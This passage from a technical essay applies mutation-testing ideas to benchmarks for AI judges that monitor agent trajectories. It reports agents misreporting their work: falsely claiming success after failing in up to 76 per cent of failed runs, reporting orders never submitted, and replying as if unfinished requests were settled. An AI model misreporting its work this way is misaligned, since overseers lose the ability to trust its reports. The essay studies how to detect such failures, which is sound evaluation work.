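| The agent books C, which is non-refundable | Kills | – | Kills | Kills |
| The agent runs the same search twice | – | – | – | Kills |
| The agent checks, books and reports B in place of A | – | – | – | – |
| **Score on the four real faults** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
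| **Score on the minimal set** | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Only judge 3 kills the missing check, and judge 3 also kills the wrong total and hotel C, so the missing check subsumes both. The repeated search also subsumes both, because only judge 4 kills it and judge 4 kills the other two as well. Neither the missing check nor the repeated search subsumes the other, so together they form the minimal set.

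On this set, judge 3's score falls from three quarters to one half, and judge 1's from one quarter to zero. The lower scores show that even the better judges have a serious weakness, which the easier faults had partly hidden. But judges 1 and 2 now score the same as a judge that detects nothing, although one can recognise an unsuitable booking and the other a wrong total. A minimal set is therefore better for comparing strong judges than for finding out what a weak one can do.

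*Breaking Models to Test the Judge* reports that its judges of class diagrams caught almost all the elements added from an unrelated domain. It warns that if such mutants dominate the total, a judge can look better than it is at detecting subtle defects. As a compromise, it suggests that builders could keep these mutants as a separate test of basic ability, or leave them out of repeated experiments to save money.

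The minimal set also depends on which judges are in the group. Suppose a fifth judge catches the missing check but not the wrong total. The missing check then no longer subsumes the wrong total, but the repeated search still does, so the minimal set stays the same. Now suppose the fifth judge is instead a program that examines the tool calls and ignores the reply. It catches the missing check, the repeated search and hotel C, but not the wrong total. No other edit then subsumes the wrong total, so it has to go back into the minimal set. A builder who had deleted it would have lost the only item that shows the program misses this error.

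Another difference is that a mutation score usually covers a whole set of tests, while a benchmark scores each judge separately. Judges 3 and 4 together kill all four faults, so they would be complete as a test suite, but neither is complete alone. A panel that rejected a run whenever either judge objected would also kill all four, but it would raise every false alarm that either judge raises.

### Difficulty and severity

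The missing check and the repeated search are equally hard, because three of the four judges miss each, but the missing check is more serious. An agent that books without checking the cancellation policy could easily cost the next user money, whereas an extra search wastes a moment. Some of the judges may have detected the repeated search but treated it as unimportant. The repeated search still accounts for half of the score in the minimal set.

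Plan-RewardBench defines hard pairs as those with a small gap in quality scores. This gap reflects how serious the fault is, not how often judges miss it, and the two are easily confused. A serious fault that almost every judge overlooks would count as easy, provided the scoring panel had caught it.

Research on programs also suggests that difficulty and importance are different. *Mutant Quality Indicators* (Papadakis, Titcheu Chekam and Le Traon) studied 1,629 real bugs from a programming contest, leaving out those that a quarter or more of the tests revealed. It called a mutant fault-revealing if every test that kills it also exposes the real bug. Such a mutant is valuable because anyone who writes a test to kill it will also find the bug.

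| Group of mutants | Share that is fault-revealing |
|---|---|
| All mutants | 3% |
| Subsuming mutants | 17% |
| Killed by at most 5% of the tests | 16% |
| Killed by at most 2.5% of the tests | 18% |

Difficult mutants were five or six times as likely as the average mutant to lead to the bug, but more than four in five of them did not. Raising the difficulty further made little difference. Selecting only subsuming mutants would also have discarded 61 per cent of the fault-revealing mutants. A mutant linked to a real bug is not necessarily severe, since the bug can be minor, but these results are a reason not to treat difficulty as a measure of value.

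A benchmark builder should therefore label each negative by difficulty and severity. Difficulty is the share of a named group of judges that fail to kill the negative, and the builder must update it as judges improve. Severity comes from the benchmark's criteria, and the people who assign it should not see the judges' results. Ghafouri's clinical faults already have severity levels. The benchmark can then report accuracy on faults that are both difficult and severe, so that a large number of trivial faults does not determine the ranking.

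Combining faults can produce negatives of this kind because one fault can hide another, as in the higher-order mutants of Wong and colleagues. In the Lyon example, judge 1 might reject the booking of C only because the reply admits that C is non-refundable. Falsely promising free cancellation would make the negative more serious, because the user would be worse off, and harder, because judge 1 might accept the run.

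### Edits that no judge kills

In the Lyon table, the row for hotel B is empty because the switch does no damage. A real fault that all four judges overlooked would have an empty row too. Kurtz and colleagues have the same problem when none of their tests kills a mutant, because the mutant may be equivalent or may just need a better test. They give it a separate node with no arrows. *PRIMG* (2025), which ranks mutants to guide automatic test writing, notes that testers can't place surviving mutants in a dynamic subsumption graph.

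A builder therefore can't use the graph to decide whether to keep an edit that no judge kills, and has to use the written criteria instead.

### Kills by chance

The row for hotel B is empty on the assumption that judges can declare a tie. Many benchmarks force them to choose, and some judges will then pick the parent by chance. One kill by a judge is therefore only weak evidence that a mutant differs from its parent, whereas one reproducible kill in software proves that the mutant isn't equivalent.

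Suppose ten judges each see the pair twice, once in each order, and choose at random every time. A judge prefers the parent in both orders with probability 1/4. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

1 − (3/4)¹⁰ ≈ 94%

On average, two or three of the ten judges would seem to kill the switch to B, so it would look like a hard fault. It would also subsume every fault that all ten judges catch. Like other mislabelled pairs, it would tend to be among the items a builder most wants to keep.

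The same can happen with the four judges in the Lyon table. If each judge chose at random on hotel B in this way, B would enter the minimal set as a third member about 25 per cent of the time. In another 21 per cent of cases, the only judge to kill it would be judge 3 or judge 4, and B would be indistinguishable in the table from the missing check or the repeated search.

Chance can also hide a real subsumption. Suppose ten judges kill the missing check, and each has a 5 per cent chance of overlooking the wrong total on a given attempt. One oversight breaks the subsumption, and the probability that all ten judges catch the wrong total is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

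A partial solution is to ask each judge many times and count a kill only above a threshold. The table compares three such rules, again for ten judges that guess on a pair of equal quality. The last column is for a single judge that recognises a real fault in 95 per cent of attempts.

| Rule for counting a kill | At least one guessing judge kills the equal-quality edit | The good judge kills the real fault |
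|---|---|---|
| Prefers the parent once | 99.9% | 95% |
| Prefers the parent in both orders | 94% | 90% |
| Prefers the parent in at least 17 of 20 attempts, ten in each order | 1.3% | 98% |

Besides requiring extra attempts, the strict rule can miss faults that a judge usually recognises. If a judge recognises a fault 80 per cent of the time, it would meet the rule only 41 per cent of the time. Looser rules produce more false alarms. When Mohammadi took three verdicts from the step judge and flagged a run if any one of them was a flag, instead of using majority voting, recall on invented promises rose from 16 to 36 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 1 to 2 per cent.

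Repeating a comparison removes only the randomness in a judge's choices. If A has the cheaper hotel, a judge that always prefers the cheaper hotel will choose A over B 20 times out of 20. To cancel out such a preference, the builder can apply the same substitution rule to many parents, so that the new hotel is cheaper in half of the pairs and more expensive in the rest. The builder then checks whether a judge kills the rule as a whole.

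*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) applies a statistical criterion to this kind of decision, using a security gateway that screens an agent's tool calls for planted instructions. The study replaces one stage of the gateway with a mutant, which counts as killed only if the exact McNemar test on the benchmark results gives p < 0.05. This test considers only the cases where the two versions' verdicts differ, and calculates how likely such an uneven split would be if each version were equally likely to be right. A mutant that makes different decisions but is about as accurate as the original can therefore be killed only by chance. The study also reports whether each killed mutant was better or worse than the original, which would help to expose reversed pairs in a reward benchmark.

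For an editing rule, the test would compare the number of pairs in which a judge flags only the edited run with the number in which it flags only the parent. A split of six to zero is significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.03), but five to zero is not (p = 0.06). With ten judges, the builder needs a threshold stricter than 0.05, or at least one judge will too often appear to kill a harmless rule.

### Trying it on real results

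Statistical significance isn't sufficient either. In Mohammadi's study, the step judge flagged nine of the 50 invented promises and none of their parents (p = 0.004). By this standard, invented promises count as killed, even though the judge missed 82 per cent of them.

The study's results also show how much the choice of threshold can matter. The table gives paired discrimination for four of the five judges. The fifth, the small model that flagged almost everything, discriminated on none of the faults.

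| Fault | Rule checker | Reply-only judge | Step judge | Majority of three step verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Issues a refund without checking eligibility | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
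| Stops before resolving the request | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Suppose a judge kills a type of fault if its discrimination on that type is at least 0.5. Only the step judge and the majority vote kill the repeated lookup, and both also kill the next four faults in the table. The repeated lookup therefore subsumes those four, and the minimal set contains only repeated lookups. No judge kills the invented promise, so it is not in the graph.

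If the threshold is 0.15 instead, three judges kill the invented promise, including the two that kill the repeated lookup, so the repeated lookup subsumes the invented promise as well. A builder who kept only the minimal set would discard the invented promise as redundant, even though it is the fault these judges most often missed.

This happens because a threshold turns detection rates of 0.18 and 1.00 into the same result. The group of judges is also too small and too uniform, since the reply-only judge, the step judge and the majority vote all use the same model. Builders should therefore use a subsumption graph to find groups of similar negatives, then compare the actual detection rates before deleting any. They could start by keeping a few examples from each group and using the remaining budget for faults on which the judges disagree.

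### Redundant for one purpose, useful for another

Whether a negative is redundant also depends on what it is for. Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023), in *Assertion Inferring Mutants*, studied tools that propose assertions, statements that should always hold when a function finishes. These tools weed out trivial assertions by keeping only those that at least one mutant violates. Seventy-two per cent of the mutants most useful for this task were not subsuming, and using only subsuming mutants lost 49 per cent of the assertions.

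In one example, a function returns the item at the front of a queue. The tool found 27 assertions in 91 minutes using all the mutants, but only five in two and a half minutes using just the subsuming ones. One of the discarded mutants would have produced 21 assertions by itself. It was redundant for testing because another mutant subsumed it, but it violated many more of the proposed assertions.

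Training a reward model may also require negatives that are redundant in a benchmark. If every judge in a group already catches wrong totals, adding more of them improves a benchmark for those judges very little. But a new reward model still has to learn to penalize wrong totals, and it might not learn this from a training set that contains only missing checks and repeated searches. No experiment has tested this for trajectories, but the possibility is a reason not to reduce training data to a benchmark's minimal set.

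A minimal set can also help builders compare sources of negatives. *Intent-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) pooled the mutants from three generators and found that the generators contributed, on average, 53.3, 39.5 and 7.2 per cent of the subsuming mutants. The builders of Plan-RewardBench could make the same comparison among natural failures, language-model edits and rule-based edits. They would first have to remove equal-quality edits. Otherwise, a source could get a larger share because its edits often do no damage and judges kill them only by luck. They would also have to use equal numbers from each source, because a larger source has more chances to contribute.

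## Do rule-made faults stand in for the mistakes agents make?

A negative can be correctly labelled, hard, and unlike the others in its benchmark, and still contain a mistake that no agent would make. Mutation testing has the same problem, because killing mutants is only useful if the same tests also catch real bugs. Software researchers have checked this on hundreds of bugs, but the evidence for agents so far comes from a few small comparisons.

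### Real bugs and mutants

Experiments by Offutt and others supported the coupling effect, the idea that tests for simple faults also catch complex ones, but their complex faults were also artificial, each made by combining several mutations. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined whether the effect extends to real bugs. The researchers collected 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each bug, they made mutants of the fixed program and compared two test sets that were identical except that only one included a test that exposes the bug. If mutants are good substitutes for real bugs, this test should also kill mutants that the other tests missed.

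For 73 per cent of the bugs, adding a test written for the bug killed more mutants. This is partly because a test that runs new code tends to kill new mutants, whatever bug it was written for. Some bugs had several suitable tests, which gave 480 comparisons in all. The extra test killed more mutants in 94 per cent of the comparisons where it ran new code, but in only 59 per cent of those where it did not.

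For 95 bugs, the extra test killed no additional mutants. Just and colleagues examined each of these bugs and concluded that 25 required a stronger version of an existing operator and 7 required a new one. In one case, a program looked for the first full stop in a name when it needed the last. An operator could imitate that mistake by swapping similar library functions. For the remaining 63 bugs, about one in six of all the bugs studied, they found no obvious operator that would help.

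A benchmark builder could use the same design. If a judge misses a real agent failure and its developer rewrites the judge's instructions to catch similar failures, the builder can check whether the new version also has higher paired discrimination on the edited runs. If it doesn't, the editing rules probably produce nothing that resembles the failure.

### Test suite size

Just and colleagues also found that test sets with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect the real bugs, but they did not control for the number of tests. A larger set kills more mutants and finds more bugs simply because it has more tests, so mutation scores and bug detection can rise together even if mutants and bugs have little in common.

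In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) drew thousands of random test suites for each of 231 real Java bugs and 68 real C bugs. When the suites varied in size, most correlations between mutation score and bug detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of equal size, they fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

Mutants were still a useful guide to better testing. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues compared the top 10 per cent of test suites by mutation score with random suites of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the high-scoring suites were more likely to find the bug, by an average of 11 percentage points in Java and 46 in C. They found no significant improvement for 40 per cent of the Java bugs and 13 per cent of the C bugs.

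The same data help explain the weak correlations. For half of the bugs, at least one mutant failed almost exactly the same tests as the bug. But less than 1 per cent of the mutants matched a bug this closely, and the rest added noise to the score.

Earlier results had also conflicted. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants are similar to real faults, but that hand-planted faults seem harder to detect than real ones. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues report that the real faults in that work came from one C program, and that Namin and Kakarla later found only a weak correlation using the same program and faults.

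For judges, general ability is likely to be a confounder, as test suite size is in mutation testing. A stronger model may do better on both edited runs and natural failures, which would make the two scores correlate even if the two kinds of fault were quite different. A benchmark builder could test for a more specific link, such as whether accuracy on edited runs with false claims predicts accuracy on natural false claims better than it predicts accuracy on other natural failures.

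### Mutants written by language models

Rules tend to make small, uniform changes. In *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared rule-based tools with language models on 851 real Java bugs. They had each tool mutate the fixed version of the program, then checked whether the tests that expose the bug also killed the mutants. They also measured how similar a mutant m is to a bug b with the Ochiai coefficient:

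similarity(m, b) = |Fₘ ∩ F_b| / √(|Fₘ| × |F_b|)

Here Fₘ and F_b are the sets of tests that fail on the mutant and on the bug. The measure is 1 if the two sets are identical. If a bug fails one test and a mutant fails that test and 99 others, the similarity is only 0.1, even though the test that exposes the bug also kills the mutant.

| Tool | Bugs with at least one matching mutant | Matching mutants | Average similarity | Mutants that compile |
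|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT (rules) | 40.1% | 23.5% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Major (rules) | 66.9% | 38.9% | 0.36 | 97% |
| BugFarm (DeepSeek-V3) | 58.9% | 48.0% | 0.18 | 77.5% |
| LLMorpheus (DeepSeek-V3) | 69.3% | 52.0% | 0.26 | 68.1% |
| LLMut (DeepSeek-V3) | 91.1% | 50.8% | 0.60 | 77.6% |

A mutant matches a bug if at least one test that exposes the bug also kills the mutant. LLMut, the prompt that Wang, Chen and colleagues wrote themselves, matched the most bugs and scored best on similarity. PIT produced about ten times as many mutants as LLMut but matched the fewest bugs, so the number of mutants doesn't explain LLMut's result.

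BugFarm uses a language model but matched fewer bugs than Major, so using a language model was not enough. LLMut's prompt includes six real bugs from another collection, which may have helped. This would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that editing operators drawn from real defects work better than invented ones. The models may also have seen some of the test bugs in training. Wang, Chen and colleagues added 246 recent bugs to guard against this, but couldn't rule it out for DeepSeek-V3.

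The language models also produced more waste. More than a fifth of their mutants did not compile, and about 7.5 per cent of LLMut's were duplicates, while Major produced no duplicates.

### What agents got wrong on their own

Mohammadi's support-desk study includes 60 runs in which Qwen2.5 14B handled the requests itself. The rule checker and a check of the final outcome flagged 13 of them, all for stopping early. In ten of these, the company had already paid the refund, and in the other three, the order belonged to a different customer. The agent should have escalated all 13.

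This is very different from the injected set, which has equal numbers of six fault types. The agent may also have repeated lookups or invented promises, which the checker can't detect. A detectable fault that never appeared in 60 runs could still occur in up to about 5 per cent of runs.

The step judge also had more trouble recognising the agent's own early stops. In a rerun of the experiment, it flagged 44 of the 50 injected early stops but only 6 of the agent's 13. Every injected stop ends with the message "I am looking into this and will get back to you", which shows that the work is unfinished. In the seven runs that the judge missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and replied as if it had settled the matter.

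If all the runs were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. But ten of the 13 failures involved the same kind of request, so they are weaker evidence than 13 unrelated failures. The same model was also both agent and judge.

The reply-only judge, which did far worse than the step judge on injected faults, flagged 11 of the 13. It also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed, while the step judge flagged 4. The reply-only judge's flag rate was 46 points higher on the 13 than on the 47, and the step judge's was 38 points higher. With so few runs, these results are too close to rank the judges. Some of the 47 may contain real faults. All four that the step judge flagged include a repeated call, which the checker can't detect as a mistake.

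The injected faults may also be harder to detect than the agent's own mistakes for a judge that sees only the reply. When Mohammadi's rules make the agent refund too much, the reply still gives the authorised amount. In all 20 natural runs where the reply reported a refund, it gave the amount the agent had actually paid, so a real overpayment would probably appear in the reply. Two thirds of the injected faults leave the reply unchanged, but that share reflects the design of the rules, and nobody knows how often real mistakes leave it unchanged.

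### Failures in larger samples

Ghafouri checked 1,260 unmodified runs by two clinical agents. A quarter broke at least one of the step checker's rules, most often because the agent skipped a laboratory check, placed a wrong order, or reported an order it had never submitted. The injected faults include all three, so those faults imitate mistakes that agents do make.

The benchmark's grader accepted 587 of the runs, and the step checker flagged nine of those. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the laboratory result that justified that decision. The injected version of a skipped check deletes the lookup but leaves an order in place. A judge might notice a missing lookup more easily when the agent placed an order than when it correctly did nothing.

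The grader rejected 673 runs, but only about 306 of them broke one of the checker's rules, so more than half failed for reasons the checker could not detect. Some of these may contain faults that the study injects but the checker misses, such as a wrong code, and others may contain faults outside the eight types. Ghafouri does not break these runs down further or report how often the judges caught the agents' own mistakes.

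Ghafouri's figure for process faults is 1.5 per cent, but they may be much more common elsewhere. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations in 27 to 78 per cent of the runs that τ-bench had counted as successes, though the agents, tasks and rules all differed from Ghafouri's.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* measures how often agents claim success after failing. The first three rows of the table come from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with agents from eight model families. The last row comes from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, and includes only failed runs in which the agent explicitly reported success or failure.

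| Tasks | Failed runs | False claims of success |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% |
| Personal apps | 1,879 | 76% |

The telecom figure may be low because the simulated user there can check the result independently. The rate also varied between models, from 13 to 79 per cent of failures on τ²-bench. The natural mix of faults changes with the agent and the task, so a benchmark can't adopt a single one. Plan-RewardBench's counts of faults in rejected runs aren't natural frequencies, because they include edited runs and depend on how the builders selected the pairs.

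Judges had difficulty with these natural false claims, and none of the five had an AUROC above 0.65 on τ²-bench. AUROC is the probability that a judge finds a random run that falsely claims success more suspicious than a random successful one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. On a paired version of the measure, Ghafouri's six judges scored between 0.81 and 0.94 across the injected clinical faults. The judges and tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of injection, but the difference is in the same direction as for the early stops.

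A simple word-based classifier trained on the agents' own τ²-bench runs scored 0.83 on new tasks. The researchers had labelled failures by phrases in the final message, which might have made them easier to detect, but an earlier version of the classifier did almost as well without that message. Injected errors may be less useful for training. Xu and Gao's word-based classifier did well on injected errors but much worse on natural ones, so a detector can learn to recognise injected errors without recognising failures in general.

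### A test with natural runs

One test offers some evidence that Plan-RewardBench's scores carry over to natural runs. Wang and colleagues had an agent, Qwen3-32B-Instruct, attempt each task from BFCL v4, a benchmark of tool calling, four times. Every judge chose one attempt per task from the same four, and BFCL's official evaluator scored the chosen attempts.

| Selection | Score on Plan-RewardBench | Score on BFCL v4 |
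|---|---|---|
| First attempt | – | 48.71 |
| Random attempt | – | 49.32 |
| Llama-3.2-8B | 50.67 | 49.41 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 66.46 | 52.13 |
| RRM-32B | 66.45 | 52.35 |
| Qwen-Max | 68.92 | 54.19 |
| Qwen-Plus | 69.96 | 55.14 |
| Perfect choice | – | 61.47 |

Qwen-Plus achieved about 48 per cent of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved. Judges with higher scores on Plan-RewardBench generally made better choices, which supports the benchmark as a whole.

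The BFCL test does not show that the rule-based edits contributed to this result. Every BFCL attempt was the agent's own, unedited work. In Plan-RewardBench, 70 per cent of the trajectories are also natural, and only 8 per cent are rule-based edits. If these edits made up 8 per cent of the pairs in every group, a judge that got 50 per cent of them right by guessing, instead of 70 per cent, would lose 1.6 points overall. The best and worst judges in the BFCL test are 19 points apart, so the table would look much the same if the rule-based pairs were useless.

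The judges' general ability may also explain much of the pattern, as test suite size does for mutants. Wang and colleagues could learn more by scoring each judge separately on natural failures, language-model edits and rule-based edits, then checking which score best predicts the judge's results on BFCL. They would need to test more than the current five judges, several of which have similar scores.

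### Rare but serious faults

Mohammadi responds to the mismatch by saying that the support-desk benchmark measures what a judge can catch, not how often each fault occurs. This is a good reason to keep rule-made faults, especially rare and serious ones. If an agent orders a tenfold overdose in one of every 1,000 runs, collecting 50 natural examples would take about 50,000 runs, and someone would have to recognise the overdoses among them.

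Ghafouri's study shows the benefit of injecting faults. Only three of the original 300 tasks call for a medication order, so natural runs would contain few dosing errors of any kind. Adding tasks and injecting faults produced the nine tenfold overdoses, and MedGemma missed four of them. A developer considering MedGemma as a safety monitor would want to know this, however rare such overdoses are.

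The answer deals with frequency but not with form. If a builder knows how often an agent makes each kind of mistake, correcting for frequency is simple:

expected detection rate = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

Here wᵢ is the share of the agent's faults that are of type i, and dᵢ is the judge's detection rate for that type. Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of wrong totals and 30 per cent of false claims of success. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, it catches 60 per cent. If nine in ten of the agent's faults are false claims and the rest are wrong totals, the expected rate falls to 36 per cent.

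This only works if the judge finds the natural and injected versions of a fault equally hard to detect. In the support-desk study, all 13 detected failures were early stops, so the formula would predict a detection rate of 88 per cent, the judge's rate for injected early stops. The actual rate was 46 per cent. No weighting could correct this, because the agent's early stops were of a different kind from the injected ones.

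Natural failures can also be easier to catch than injected ones. An edited run usually has a single fault in otherwise good work, whereas an agent that goes wrong may make several mistakes, any of which could alert the judge. Similarly, the hand-planted bugs in Andrews's study were harder to detect than the real ones. The direction of the bias can therefore differ between fault types, so a builder needs some natural examples of each common type to determine it.

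False alarms also matter more when faults are rare. Ghafouri estimates that only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be right if 1 per cent of runs were faulty, and 63 per cent if 5 per cent were. Injected faults can show that a judge notices an overdose, but whether people can act on its warnings depends on how often it flags ordinary runs of the agent it monitors.
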